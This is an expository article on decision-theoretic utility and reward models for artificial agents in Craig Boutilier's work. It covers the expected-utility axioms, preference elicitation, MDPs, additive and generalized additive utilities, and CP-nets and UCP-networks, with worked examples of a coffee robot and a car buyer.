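# Utility and reward models for artificial agents in the decision-theoretic tradition of Craig Boutilier

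## Preferences, utility functions and rewards

A computer program that acts on someone's behalf needs some account of what that person wants. In decision theory, the study of how to choose when results are uncertain, that account is a utility function. It assigns a number to each possible outcome so that the option with the highest average number is the one the person would pick. When a program has to act many times in a row, as a robot does, its designers usually supply the numbers step by step and call them rewards. The mathematics goes back to the 1940s. Since the 1990s, computer scientists have done most of the work of turning it into methods that a machine can use with numbers obtained from real people.

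Craig Boutilier is one of the central figures in that work. According to the University of Toronto's *Craig Boutilier's Academic Biography*, he earned his doctorate at Toronto in 1992, taught at the University of British Columbia, returned to Toronto in 1999 and joined Google as a Principal Scientist in January 2015. The publications on Google Research's *Craig Boutilier* page include a 2025 paper on training large language models to ask people clarifying questions about their preferences. In *Craig Boutilier's Research Interests*, he describes preference elicitation (finding out a person's utilities by asking questions or observing choices) as a bottleneck for any software that acts for a user. The questions he sets himself there concern how to represent preferences compactly, elicit them with little effort, and make good decisions while they are still partly unknown.

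### Goals and preferences

The lecture slides *CSC384* (Boutilier, 2002) introduce the subject with a robot that is asked to fetch coffee. The coffee maker is broken, so the robot reports that it has no plan. The problem is that the instruction only specifies a goal, which divides outcomes into successes and failures but doesn't rank the outcomes within either group. Bringing tea therefore counts as no better than bringing nothing. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011), a survey first published in 1999, points out that AI planning research generally treated all plans that reach the goal as equally good. By that standard, coffee after a thirty-minute wait is as good as coffee now.

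A ranking solves much of this problem. In the University of Toronto's *2534 Lecture 2*, from a later course of Boutilier's, the user prefers coffee to orange juice and orange juice to tea, so a robot with that list can move down it when the first choice is missing. The ranking can also account for waiting if the user ranks pairs of drink and delay, such as tea now against coffee in 45 minutes. But planning with a ranking takes more computation, because the robot can't stop at the first plan that works, as it could with a goal. It has to make sure that no better plan exists, which generally means searching the whole space of plans.

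The ranking has to be connected, meaning that for any two outcomes the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. It also has to be transitive, so someone who prefers coffee to tea and tea to juice must also prefer coffee to juice. Boutilier defends transitivity with the "money pump". Someone who prefers coffee to tea, tea to juice and juice to coffee will pay a dollar to swap juice for tea, another to swap tea for coffee, and a third to swap coffee for juice. They end up with the original juice and three dollars less, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

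### Why a ranking is not enough

If every action had one certain result, the ranking would be enough to make every choice. The Toronto lecture then adds a 5% chance of damage to the robot in the coffee room and a 1% chance at the juice machine. Coffee is better than juice, and either is better than a damaged robot, but that ranking doesn't determine whether the better drink is worth four extra percentage points of risk. The choice is between two lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Going for coffee is a lottery with a 0.95 probability of coffee and a 0.05 probability of damage.

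A calculation in the 2002 slides shows that a ranking of outcomes may not determine the best action. A robot sent to fetch coffee spills it 20% of the time, which leaves a mess and no coffee. It can also stay where it is, which leaves neither. The user ranks coffee without a mess first, neither second, and a mess without coffee last. If these outcomes have values of 10, 5 and 0, fetching coffee averages 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, and staying put gives 5. Raising the middle value from 5 to 9 keeps the ranking the same but makes staying put the better choice, by 9 to 8. Two users who rank every outcome the same way may therefore want the robot to act differently because their preferences differ in strength.

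### The axioms and the theorem

A user could never finish ranking the lotteries directly, because there are infinitely many. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that this is unnecessary if the ranking satisfies a few conditions. *Lecture 11 Utility Theory* (Boutilier, Poupart and Larson, 2008) gives a textbook version of this result with six axioms.

The first two, orderability and transitivity, are the conditions above, now applied to lotteries. Continuity requires that if a person prefers coffee to juice and juice to tea, there is some probability p at which they like juice for certain as much as a lottery that yields coffee with probability p and tea otherwise. Substitutability allows an outcome in a lottery to be replaced by another that the person likes equally well. Monotonicity requires that when two lotteries offer the same two prizes, the person prefers the one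 with the higher chance of the better prize. Decomposability concerns lotteries whose prizes are themselves lotteries. For example, a coin toss for a ticket with a 50% chance of winning coffee is worth the same as a 25% chance of coffee. The Toronto slides call this "no fun gambling", since it doesn't allow for enjoyment of the draw itself.

The theorem states that if a person's preferences satisfy these axioms, there is a utility function U on outcomes such that the person weakly prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M), where

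$$EU(L) = \sum_i p_i\,U(x_i)$$

and L yields outcome $x_i$ with probability $p_i$.

In outline, the proof constructs the utility function from gambles between the best and worst outcomes, which have utilities 1 and 0. By continuity, every other outcome x is as good as some gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p. Let U(x) be that p, which is unique by monotonicity. In a lottery that yields each outcome $x_i$ with probability $p_i$, substitutability allows each outcome to be replaced by its equivalent gamble. Decomposability then reduces the lottery to a single gamble between the best and worst outcomes, in which the probability of the best is $\sum_i p_i U(x_i)$, the lottery's expected utility. By monotonicity, the person prefers the lottery for which this probability is larger.

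The principle of maximum expected utility, under which an agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, follows because that action is the lottery the person likes best. The utilities already reflect the person's caution about risk, so it needs no separate treatment. The Toronto lecture gives the example of a choice between 100,000 dollars for certain and an even chance of 200,000 dollars or nothing. It suggests that many people value the gamble at only about 40,000 dollars, which is 60,000 less than its average payout. If nothing has a utility of 0 and 200,000 dollars has a utility of 1, such a person's utility for 40,000 dollars is 0.5, and maximising expected utility reproduces their caution.

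The theorem's authority depends on its axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes the claim that rationality requires them as controversial, and real people violate them in well-documented ways. There is also a dispute over whether a person whom a utility function can represent really has one or merely behaves as if they did. According to the encyclopedia, most contemporary decision theorists take utility to measure preference, whereas the classical utilitarians took it to measure pleasure. The preference reading suits the designer of an agent fairly well, because the agent has to choose as the person would and needs no theory of the person's happiness.

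### What the numbers mean

The theorem determines the utility function only up to a positive affine change, which multiplies every utility by the same positive number and adds the same constant to each (aU + b, with a > 0). These are the only changes that always preserve the ranking of lotteries. For example, tripling the coffee robot's utilities of 10, 5 and 0 and adding 2 gives 32, 17 and 2. Fetching coffee then has an expected utility of 26 and staying put has 17, so fetching is still better.

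Moving the middle number from 5 to 9 is a different kind of change, because no stretching or shifting of the whole scale can produce it. Having neither coffee nor mess was halfway between worst and best, and is now nine-tenths of the way up. The meaningful content of a utility function is the ratios between differences in utility. A utility of 10 means nothing by itself, and it does not mean twice as good as 5.

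This freedom lets an analyst set anyone's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. But the theorem does not imply that one person's 0.8 equals another's, so adding or averaging utilities across people requires a further assumption.

### Standard gambles and bound queries

The proof also gives a way to measure utilities. Boutilier (2014) illustrates this with cars in *2534 Lecture 3*. Suppose a buyer likes car 7 best and car 22 least, so car 7 has utility 1 and car 22 has utility 0. To find the utility of car 3, the analyst describes a lottery that gives either car 7 or car 22, and asks what probability of getting car 7 would make the buyer indifferent between the lottery and car 3 for certain. This question is called the standard gamble. If the buyer answers 0.85, the lottery has expected utility 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.85, so car 3 also has utility 0.85.

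Few buyers could confidently say why the answer is 0.85 rather than 0.8, and Boutilier considers it unreasonable to ask for such precision. His remedy is the bound query, in which the analyst fixes the probability and asks a yes-or-no question, such as "Would you rather have car 3 than an 80% chance of car 7 and a 20% chance of car 22?" A yes means the utility of car 3 is at least 0.8. If the buyer then prefers the gamble when the chance of car 7 is raised to 90%, the utility is at most 0.9. Each answer is easier to give than a number but carries much less information, since it only narrows an interval. Always asking at the midpoint halves the interval each time, so the analyst needs seven answers per car to bring its width below 0.01.

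Doing this for every car on the market would be infeasible, which is one reason to write utility as a sum of terms that each cover only a few attributes, such as colour and engine power. The other solution is to ask the user for less information. In *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, Boutilier (2002) observes that an optimal decision can usually be made with incomplete knowledge of the user's preferences, because some outcomes cannot occur in the given situation and the utilities of others hardly affect the choice.

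In the example of the robot that risks damage, let coffee have utility 1, a damaged robot 0 and juice an unknown v. The coffee errand has expected utility 0.95 and the juice errand 0.99v, so juice is the better errand exactly when v exceeds 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. One bound query at that probability is enough to choose between them. If the user would take juice for certain over a 96% chance of coffee and a 4% chance of a damaged robot, the robot should fetch juice. The choice is the same whether v is 0.97 or 0.99, and it doesn't depend on the utility of tea as long as tea is not on offer.

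### Decisions in sequence

A robot that serves an office all day makes thousands of decisions, and each changes the situation in which it makes the next. The standard model for such a sequence of decisions is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of moving from each state to each other state under each action, and a reward for each state and action. In the office example from the 1999 survey, a state records where the robot is, how tidy the laboratory is, whether mail is waiting, whether the user has asked for coffee, and whether the robot is carrying either, which gives 400 states. A move to the next room might succeed 90% of the time. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state contains everything in the past that helps to predict the future.

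A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Unlike an ordinary plan, which is a fixed sequence of actions, a policy can respond to what happens. Boutilier, Poupart and Larson give an example in which the first action leads to one state with probability 0.9 and to another with probability 0.1. The best second action differs between the two states, so no fixed sequence is right in both cases. With two actions and two steps, there are four plans but eight policies, and the policies can do everything the plans can.

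The reward is the number the agent receives at one step. Boutilier and colleagues define it as a reward for being in a state minus a cost for the action taken there. To encourage a robot to deliver mail, they give it 10 in every state where no mail is waiting and it is carrying none, and subtract 1 for every action other than staying put.

The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole history, with later rewards counting for less:

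$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t, \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step t and γ is the discount factor. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot stays put for one step while mail arrives, then picks up the mail, moves twice and delivers it. It earns 10 at the start, loses 1 at each of the next four steps, and earns 10 again on delivery. Without discounting, the total is 16. With discounting, it is 10 − 0.9 − 0.81 − 0.729 − 0.6561 + 5.9049, or about 12.8. The survey gives 12.2 because it also subtracts a discounted penalty for a further action in the final state. One justification for discounting is that a reward received sooner may be invested. Another is that the robot may break down, with probability 1 − γ at each step, and then earn nothing more.

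Value is the expected return from a state under a given policy, and an optimal policy maximises it. The survey also uses "value" for the return of a single history, which later writers on reinforcement learning mostly do not. In terms of the earlier theory, a history is an outcome, a policy is a lottery over histories, and the return is the utility function, so choosing an optimal policy is maximising expected utility. The MDP adds the substantive assumption that the utility of a history is a discounted sum of numbers attached to its steps, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms do not imply.

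In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the agent may not know the current state. It receives observations instead, such as readings from a mail sensor that detects waiting mail 92% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time. The agent keeps a probability distribution over states, called a belief state, updates it after every action and observation, and uses it to choose actions.

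## Breaking a utility function into parts, 1967–2004

Listing a utility for every option works for a robot that can fetch one of three drinks but not for a car buyer, because each attribute of a car, such as colour, doors or engine power, multiplies the number of possible cars. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012; first presented in 2005) uses a car-rental problem with 26 attributes, each with two to nine values, which allows 61,917,364,224 different cars. A customer who answered seven yes-or-no questions per car, at one question a second, would need more than 13,000 years to value them all.

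In their 1995 paper *Graphical models for preference and utility*, Bacchus and Grove (2013) pointed out that the same problem arises in probability theory, where a distribution over many variables also needs a number for every combination of their values. Researchers had already made such distributions manageable by finding independent variables, which lets a few small tables replace one huge one. Bacchus and Grove proposed doing the same for utilities, using notions of independence that decision analysts had developed by the 1970s.

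### Independence between attributes

Preferential independence is the weakest of these notions. A group of attributes is preferentially independent of the rest if the person ranks its values in the same order whatever values the other attributes take. For example, colour is preferentially independent for a buyer who prefers red to blue whatever the car's engine or number of doors.

Utility independence extends this requirement to lotteries, so the buyer's ranking of lotteries over colours must not change with the rest of the car. This implies preferential independence, because getting a colour for certain is a lottery with one prize, but the converse is false. Suppose a buyer ranks red above blue and blue above grey in every car, but likes blue nearly as much as red in two-door cars and hardly more than grey in four-door cars. Offered blue for certain or a coin toss between red and grey,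 the buyer takes blue on a two-door car and the coin toss on a four-door car. An analyst who measured this buyer's utility for blue would get a different number for each kind of car.

Utility independence still doesn't guarantee that utility is a sum of separate terms. In Bacchus and Grove's example, a person's utility is 5 when healthy and wealthy, 2 when healthy but not wealthy, 1 when wealthy but not healthy, and 0 when neither. Each attribute is utility independent of the other, since the person always prefers a higher chance of health and a higher chance of wealth. But health adds 4 to the person's utility when they are wealthy and only 2 when they are not, so its contribution isn't a fixed number.

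This function is a product, up to a constant. If good health scores 3 and bad health 1, and wealth scores 2 and poverty 1, multiplying the two scores and subtracting 1 gives the function's values of 5, 2, 1 and 0. Bacchus and Grove take the general result from Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 textbook. If every group of attributes is utility independent of the rest, the utility function is either a sum or a product of single-attribute functions, up to a constant. If only the individual attributes are utility independent, the function may also need a separate constant for each combination of attributes, so the number of constants can again grow exponentially.

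### Additive utility

An additive utility function is a sum with one term per attribute:

$$u(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i\,v_i(x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the outcome's value on attribute i, the local value function $v_i$ scores that value from 0 to 1, and the weight $\lambda_i$ determines how much the attribute counts. The weights add up to 1. Grading rubrics that total weighted scores on separate criteria have the same form. Boutilier gives this example for a car buyer:

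| Attribute | Weight | Local values |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.2 | red 1.0, blue 0.7, grey 0.0 |
| Doors | 0.3 | two 1.0, four 0.8, hatchback 0.2, wagon 0.0 |
| Power | 0.5 | 350 hp 1.0, 280 hp 0.7, 150 hp 0.0 |

A red two-door car with 280 horsepower has utility 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85. Listing a utility for each of the 36 cars in the table would take 34 numbers, once the best and worst cars are set to 1 and 0. The additive function needs six: the four local values that aren't 0 or 1, and two of the weights, since the three weights sum to 1.

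The saving depends on a strong assumption. In this model, having blue instead of red costs the buyer 0.06 on every car, whether it's a fast two-door or a slow wagon. The exact condition for an additive function concerns lotteries. A lottery's marginal for an attribute is the probability it gives to each value of that attribute, ignoring everything else. A person's utility function is additive if and only if they are indifferent between any two lotteries that have the same marginal for every attribute. Boutilier illustrates the condition with two lotteries over two attributes, which could be colour and doors:

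| Car | Lottery 1 | Lottery 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red, two-door | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Blue, two-door | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Red, four-door | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Blue, four-door | 0.40 | 0.28 |

Both lotteries give a 60% chance of red and a 30% chance of two doors, but in Lottery 1 every two-door car is red, while in Lottery 2 the colour is independent of the number of doors. A buyer with an additive utility function is indifferent between them, so no additive function can represent a buyer who prefers Lottery 1 because they think two-door cars ought to be red.

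One direction of the proof is immediate. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, and the expected value of each term depends only on the marginal distribution of its attribute. Lotteries with the same marginals therefore have the same expected utility.

For the other direction, take two attributes and choose any outcome $(x_1^*, x_2^*)$ as a reference. Now compare two coin tosses. One yields $(x_1, x_2)$ or the reference outcome, and the other yields $(x_1, x_2^*)$ or $(x_1^*, x_2)$. In both, each attribute takes its reference value half the time and its other value half the time, so the marginals are equal and the person is indifferent:

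$$\tfrac12 u(x_1,x_2) + \tfrac12 u(x_1^*,x_2^*) = \tfrac12 u(x_1,x_2^*) + \tfrac12 u(x_1^*,x_2)$$

Doubling both sides and rearranging gives

$$u(x_1,x_2) = u(x_1,x_2^*) + \left[u(x_1^*,x_2) - u(x_1^*,x_2^*)\right]$$

The first term on the right depends only on $x_1$ and the bracket depends only on $x_2$, so the utility function is a sum of one term per attribute.

The person in the health and wealth example fails this test. If all four combinations are equally likely, expected utility is 2. A coin toss between having both and having neither gives the same 50% chance of health and of wealth, but its expected utility is 2.5.

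Additive functions are also easy to elicit. To score the colours, the analyst asks which is best and which is worst, then places each remaining colour between them with a standard gamble, such as blue for certain against a 70% chance of red and a 30% chance of grey. The questions don't need to mention doors or engines, because those can't affect the answers. The weights require questions about whole cars. The analyst picks a reference car, and Boutilier suggests using the one the customer drives now. For each attribute, the customer then assigns a utility to two versions of that car, one with the attribute at its best value and one at its worst. The difference between the two utilities is the attribute's weight. With n attributes this takes 2n questions about whole cars, each differing from a familiar car in a single respect.

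### Generalized additive utility

Many people's preferences lie somewhere between the additive model and no structure at all. A buyer may want red on a two-door car and blue on a four-door one, yet have no view on how colour should go with engine power. A generalized additive (GAI) utility function allows for this with a sum of terms over small groups of attributes, which may overlap:

$$u(x) = u_1(x_{I_1}) + \dots + u_m(x_{I_m})$$

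where $I_1, \dots, I_m$ are the groups and $x_{I_j}$ is the part of the outcome that concerns group j. Boutilier's example has one table for colour and doors, with weight 0.4, and another for doors and power, with weight 0.6:

| Colour and doors (weight 0.4) | Value | Doors and power (weight 0.6) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, two-door | 1.0 | Two-door, 350 hp | 1.0 |
| Blue, four-door | 0.9 | Four-door, 350 hp | 0.7 |
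| Red, four-door | 0.6 | Two-door, 280 hp | 0.65 |
| Blue, two-door | 0.4 | Four-door, 280 hp | 0.55 |

The red two-door car with 280 horsepower now has utility 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.79. The same sum for all eight cars gives:

| | 280 hp | 350 hp |
|---|---|---|
| Red, two-door | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Blue, four-door | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Red, four-door | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Blue, two-door | 0.55 | 0.76 |

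The economist Peter Fishburn introduced the model in 1967 as "interdependent value additivity". Bacchus and Grove, who had not seen the condition defined explicitly in the literature, gave it its present name in 1995. A person has a GAI utility function for a given set of groups if and only if they are indifferent between any two lotteries with the same marginal on each group. This is the condition for additive utility, with groups in place of single attributes. In the example, the buyer cares how colour goes with doors and how doors go with power. If two lotteries give those pairs the same probabilities, the buyer is indifferent between them, even if red cars have big engines more often in one than in the other.

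Additive utility is the special case in which every group contains one attribute. A single group containing all the attributes gives the full list, so every utility function is a GAI function for some choice of groups. The model therefore helps only when the groups are small. In the car-rental problem, Braziunas and Boutilier use 13 groups of at most five attributes, which need 378 numbers instead of 62 billion.

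Bacchus and Grove also show how to find the groups. They draw a point for each attribute and join two points unless, with all the other attributes fixed, the person doesn't care whether the two attributes' values are correlated. The groups are the largest sets of points in which every pair is joined. For the car buyer, lines join colour to doors and doors to power, so the method recovers the two groups above. But it can miss structure. If utility is a sum of three terms, one for each pair of three attributes, all three points are joined and the method returns one group of three. With ten values per attribute, that group needs a table of 1,000 entries, when three tables of 100 would be enough.

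GAI functions also save work when outcomes are uncertain. To find an action's expected utility, a program needs only the probabilities of the combinations within each group, because the expected utility is the sum of the terms' expected values. Bacchus and Grove note that a product of single-attribute functions offers no clear advantage of this kind, even though it needs just as few numbers.

### Why overlapping tables have no fixed values

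The overlap between groups makes elicitation harder. In the example, colour and doors contribute 0.40 for a red two-door car and 0.24 for a red four-door one. Suppose an analyst subtracts 0.2 from the colour-and-doors contribution of every two-door car and adds 0.2 to the corresponding doors-and-power contribution. The two changes cancel, so all eight cars keep the same utilities. But red with two doors now contributes 0.20, less than the 0.24 for red with four doors, so their order in the colour-and-doors table has reversed.

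Any amount can move between two tables in this way as long as it depends only on the attributes the tables share. So there are infinitely many ways to split the same utility function over the same groups, and an entry in one table has no meaning without the others. Braziunas and Boutilier (2007), in *Minimax Regret Based Elicitation of Generalized Additive Utilities*, warn that an analyst who fills in each table separately risks badly misrepresenting what the person wants.

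Fishburn's 1967 paper contains the repair. It expresses every utility through the utilities of complete outcomes, which do have a fixed meaning once the best and worst outcomes are set. Choose a reference outcome with colour $c^0$, doors $d^0$ and power $p^0$. Then, for the two groups in the example,

$$u(c,d,p) = u(c,d,p^0) + u(c^0,d,p) - u(c^0,d,p^0)$$

The first two terms both include the effect of the doors, so the third subtracts it once. If the reference is a blue four-door car with 280 horsepower, the formula for the utility of a red two-door car with 350 horsepower adds the utilities of a red two-door with 280 horsepower (0.79) and a blue two-door with 350 (0.76), then subtracts that of a blue two-door with 280 (0.55). The result is 1.00, which matches the table.

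For any number of groups, the formula follows the same pattern of adding and subtracting:

$$u(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} (-1)^{j+1} \sum_{i_1 < \dots < i_j} u\big(x[I_{i_1} \cap \dots \cap I_{i_j}]\big)$$

where $x[I]$ is the outcome that agrees with x on the attributes in I and has reference values everywhere else. It adds a term for each group, subtracts one for the overlap of each pair of groups, adds one for each overlap of three, and so on.

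Collecting these terms by group gives what Braziunas and Boutilier call the canonical decomposition. In the example, the colour-and-doors term is $u(c,d,p^0)$, and the doors-and-power term is $u(c^0,d,p) - u(c^0,d,p^0)$. For a given reference outcome and order of groups, every entry now has one correct value.

### Local questions and global scaling

A method that Christophe Gonzales and Patrice Perny published in 2004 uses Fishburn's formula directly as a questionnaire, with standard gambles over complete outcomes. But a complete outcome in the car-rental problem has 26 attributes, and the 2007 paper cites research from 1978 according to which people can meaningfully compare outcomes with no more than five or six attributes.

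Braziunas and Boutilier solved this in 2005 by asking about one group at a time while holding a few neighbouring attributes fixed. These neighbours, called the group's conditioning set, are the attributes outside the group that share another group with one of its members. For the group containing colour and doors, the only such attribute is power, because it shares a group with doors. The analyst fixes power at its reference level and asks something like "Assuming the engine has 280 horsepower, would you rather have a blue four-door car, or a gamble with a 60% chance of a red two-door and a 40% chance of a blue two-door?"

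They prove that once the conditioning set is fixed at its reference values, the answer can't depend on any other attribute. This is because every term of the utility function that involves an attribute in the group covers only that group and its conditioning set. All the other terms contribute the same amount to the certain option and to both prizes of the gamble, so they cancel.

The example also shows that the question has no definite answer unless it specifies the engine. At 280 horsepower, the red two-door has utility 0.79, the blue two-door 0.55 and the blue four-door 0.69. The buyer is indifferent when the chance of the red two-door is (0.69 − 0.55)/(0.79 − 0.55), or about 58%. At 350 horsepower, the three utilities are 1.00, 0.76 and 0.78, and that chance falls to about 8%. If luggage capacity shared no group with colour or doors, the question could leave it out.

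These questions place every combination within a group on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The scales of different groups still need a common unit, which the weights provide in the additive case. For each group, the analyst asks for the utility of two complete outcomes, one with the group at its best combination and one with it at its worst. All other attributes are at their reference levels in both. For colour and doors these utilities are 0.79 and 0.55, so the full scale for that group is worth 0.24. A model with m groups needs at most 2m such questions, or 26 for the car-rental problem. This is the same number as for an additive model with m attributes, so the overlaps change how the program combines the answers but add no questions about complete outcomes.

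To test the method, Braziunas and Boutilier simulated customers of the car-rental company by drawing 30 utility functions from each of three probability distributions. The program asked yes-or-no local questions, choosing each one by how much its answer was expected to improve the recommended car. After 50 questions, it had at least halved the gap between the recommended car and the best one. Choosing local questions at random closed at most 20% of the gap after 100 questions. The program took about a second to pick a question, fast enough for use with a real customer.

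The test favoured the method in several ways. The simulated customers never made a mistake, the program was given the distribution their utilities came from, and the questions about complete cars were treated as already answered. Braziunas and Boutilier also took the groups as given, and they name finding them as a priority for further work. A wrong grouping would be a serious problem, because the proof that local questions have definite answers depends on the groups being right.

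### Preferences without numbers

Ordinary users may not put up with even an easy gamble. In *CP-nets*, first published in 2004, Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011) start instead from statements that people make anyway. They borrow an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife that a round table would be better than a square one for their living room. He meant only that a round table would be better than a square one of similar height, wood and price. Such a preference holds *ceteris paribus*, or all else equal.

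A conditional preference network, or CP-net, is a diagram of conditional preferences. An arrow from one attribute, called the parent, to another means that the person's preference over the second depends on the value of the first. Each attribute has a table that ranks its values for every combination of its parents' values. In the paper's simplest example, soup is the parent of wine because a diner who prefers fish soup to vegetable soup wants white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup.

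These statements are enough to rank all four dinners. Fish soup with white wine ranks above fish soup with red, according to the wine table. Fish soup with red ranks above vegetable soup with red because the wine is the same and the diner prefers fish soup. Vegetable soup with red ranks above vegetable soup with white, again according to the wine table.

The middle comparison implies that the right soup with the wrong wine beats the wrong soup with the right wine, which the diner never stated. In any CP-net, violating a parent's preference is worse than violating a child's. A diner who cared more about matching the wine than about the soup would prefer vegetable soup when the wine is red. Their preference for soup would depend on the wine, so the arrows would run in both directions. CP-nets can contain such cycles, but for some cyclic networks no ranking satisfies every statement. Without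 cycles, at least one ranking always does, and Boutilier and colleagues mostly restrict themselves to that case.

A program can find the best outcome in time proportional to the number of attributes. It goes through the attributes with parents before children and assigns each the best value given the values already chosen. Suppose the diner also prefers meat to fish as a main course, and wants fish soup before meat but vegetable soup before fish. The program picks meat, then fish soup, then white wine. If the kitchen has run out of meat, it starts with fish, then picks vegetable soup and red wine.

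The sweep can start from any other dinner that meets the same constraints and go through it one attribute at a time. Each step either leaves the dinner as it was or improves it, all else equal, and the sweep always ends at the same dinner, so that dinner must be better than all the others. Boutilier and colleagues describe a system for medical records that uses this procedure to rearrange a document after each of the reader's clicks. A CP-net stored with the document represents the physician's preferences about which images and notes to show together, and the reader's latest choices are the constraints.

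Comparing two given outcomes is much harder. No table directly compares a dinner of fish soup, meat and red wine with one of fish soup, fish and white wine, so a program has to find a chain of single changes from one to the other, each an improvement according to some table. Starting from the fish dinner, it can switch to vegetable soup, which is better before fish, then to red wine, which goes better with vegetable soup, then to meat, and finally back to fish soup, which is better before meat. This shows that the meat dinner is better, but the program has to replace the fish soup and restore it later. With many attributes, there may be an enormous number of chains to search. *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) cites a 2002 proof by Carmel Domshlak and Ronen Brafman that the problem is NP-hard even without cycles, which means that no known method solves every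 case quickly, though some special cases are easier.

Sometimes no chain connects two dinners in either direction. Vegetable soup, meat and white wine has the preferred main course, but the soup is wrong for the meat and the wine is wrong for the soup. Vegetable soup, fish and red wine has only the main course wrong. The network ranks neither dinner above the other, because the diner never said whether a wrong main course is worse than a wrong soup and a wrong wine together. A CP-net also can't evaluate a gamble between dinners, since it contains only a ranking.

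### Adding numbers to the network

Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman (2013), in *UCP-Networks*, first presented in 2001, combine the two approaches. A UCP-network has the arrows of a CP-net, but each table contains numbers instead of rankings, and the utility of an outcome is the sum of one entry from each table:

$$u(x) = \sum_i f_i(x_i, \mathbf{u}_i)$$

where $\mathbf{u}_i$ stands for the values of attribute i's parents. The paper's example has four yes-or-no attributes. A and B have no parents, C depends on both of them, and D depends on C. With A and B present and C and D absent, the entries are 5, 5, 0.1 and 0.3, for a utility of 10.4. To compare two outcomes, a program adds up two short lists of numbers. Because each table covers an attribute and its parents, the function is a GAI utility function and can also be used to evaluate lotteries.

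The numbers must be consistent with the arrows. If the diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup all else equal, then fish soup must have the higher total with either wine. Suppose fish soup is worth 5, vegetable soup 0, a wine that suits the soup 2 and any other wine 0. The four dinners then have utilities 7, 5, 2 and 0, which matches their order in the CP-net. If fish soup were worth only 1, then with red wine it would total 1 and vegetable soup would total 2. The preference between soups would then depend on the wine, which contradicts the network.

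The general requirement is that each attribute dominates its children. Whenever $x_1$ is at least as good as $x_2$ for an attribute X with parents' values $\mathbf{u}$, the numbers must satisfy

$$f_X(x_1,\mathbf{u}) - f_X(x_2,\mathbf{u}) \ge \sum_i \left[f_{Y_i}(y_i, x_2, \dots) - f_{Y_i}(y_i, x_1, \dots)\right]$$

for all values of the children $Y_i$ and of the children's other parents, which the dots stand for. The left side is what the person gains in X's own table by having the better value. The right side is what they lose in the children's tables. In the example, switching from vegetable to fish soup when the wine is red gains 5 and loses 2. Boutilier and colleagues prove that a network of numbers is a valid UCP-network exactly when every attribute meets this condition.

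Checking it can take a long time when an attribute has many relatives, so they also give a simpler test. The smallest difference between any two values in an attribute's table must be at least the sum of the largest differences in its children's tables. Every network that passes this test is valid, though some valid networks fail it.

The restriction makes two computations easier. A program can find the best outcome with the same forward sweep as in a CP-net, whereas an unrestricted GAI function can require exponential time, depending on how the groups overlap. The program can also compare risky actions without evaluating the whole function. Attributes near the top of the network tend to matter most, so the program computes their expected contributions first. It can stop once one action leads all the others by more than the remaining tables could make up.

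To elicit utilities, Boutilier and colleagues suggest asking the person for the arrows and the values within each table, which they expect to be fairly easy, and leaving the weights that connect the tables unknown at first. Utility and the dominance condition are both linear in those weights, so it is practical to compute how much a decision could lose in the worst case while the weights are uncertain.

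But some ordinary preferences don't fit. The paper gives the example of two attributes with utility 9 when both are present, 8 when neither is, and 1 or 2 when only one is. The preference for each depends on the other, so neither can be the parent. The car buyer above has the same problem, preferring red for a two-door car and blue for a four-door one, but also two doors for a red car and four for a blue one. Boutilier and colleagues suggest merging such attributes into one, which here would have the four combinations of colour and doors as its values. That doesn't help this buyer much, because their ranking of the combinations changes with power. At 280 horsepower they prefer the red four-door to the blue two-door, by 0.57 to 0.55, and at 350 they prefer the blue two-door, by 0.76 to 0.66. Power would have to be a parent of the merged attribute, whose table would list all eight cars.

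## Reward added up over time, from 1995

For a robot that works in an office all day, an outcome is a whole history of states and actions. The 1999 office example has 400 states, so ten steps allow about 10²⁶ state sequences if any state can follow any other. No user could value each of these individually. In their survey, Boutilier and colleagues start from a utility function V over histories and then look for structure in it.

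They make two assumptions. V is time-separable if one fixed rule computes it from the rewards and costs at the separate steps, and additive if that rule is a sum:

$$V(h) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left[R(s_t) - C(s_t,a_t)\right] + R(s_T)$$

Here R and C are the state rewards and action costs, and T is the number of steps. This is an additive utility function with steps in place of attributes, but it is more restrictive. A car's colour and its doors have separate tables, whereas all the steps of a history share one table of rewards, which only a discount factor may reduce. The same table applies to histories of any length.

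If the robot never stops working, the plain sum of its rewards can grow without limit. The usual remedy is discounting, but Boutilier and Martin Puterman proposed in 1995 that AI planning use the average reward per step instead. Under that criterion, a delay of any fixed length does not lower a plan's value, because the delay's effect on the average disappears in the long run.

### Splitting the reward for a single step

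A table of 400 rewards is still long, and most of its entries repeat because the user doesn't care where the robot is standing. In the survey's example, the designer subtracts 3 while a coffee request is outstanding and 2 while mail is waiting or the robot is carrying it. The laboratory has five levels of tidiness, from 0 to 4, and the designer subtracts 1 for each level below 4. If the user is waiting for coffee, the robot is holding the mail, and the laboratory is at tidiness level 1, the reward is −3 − 2 − 3 = −8.

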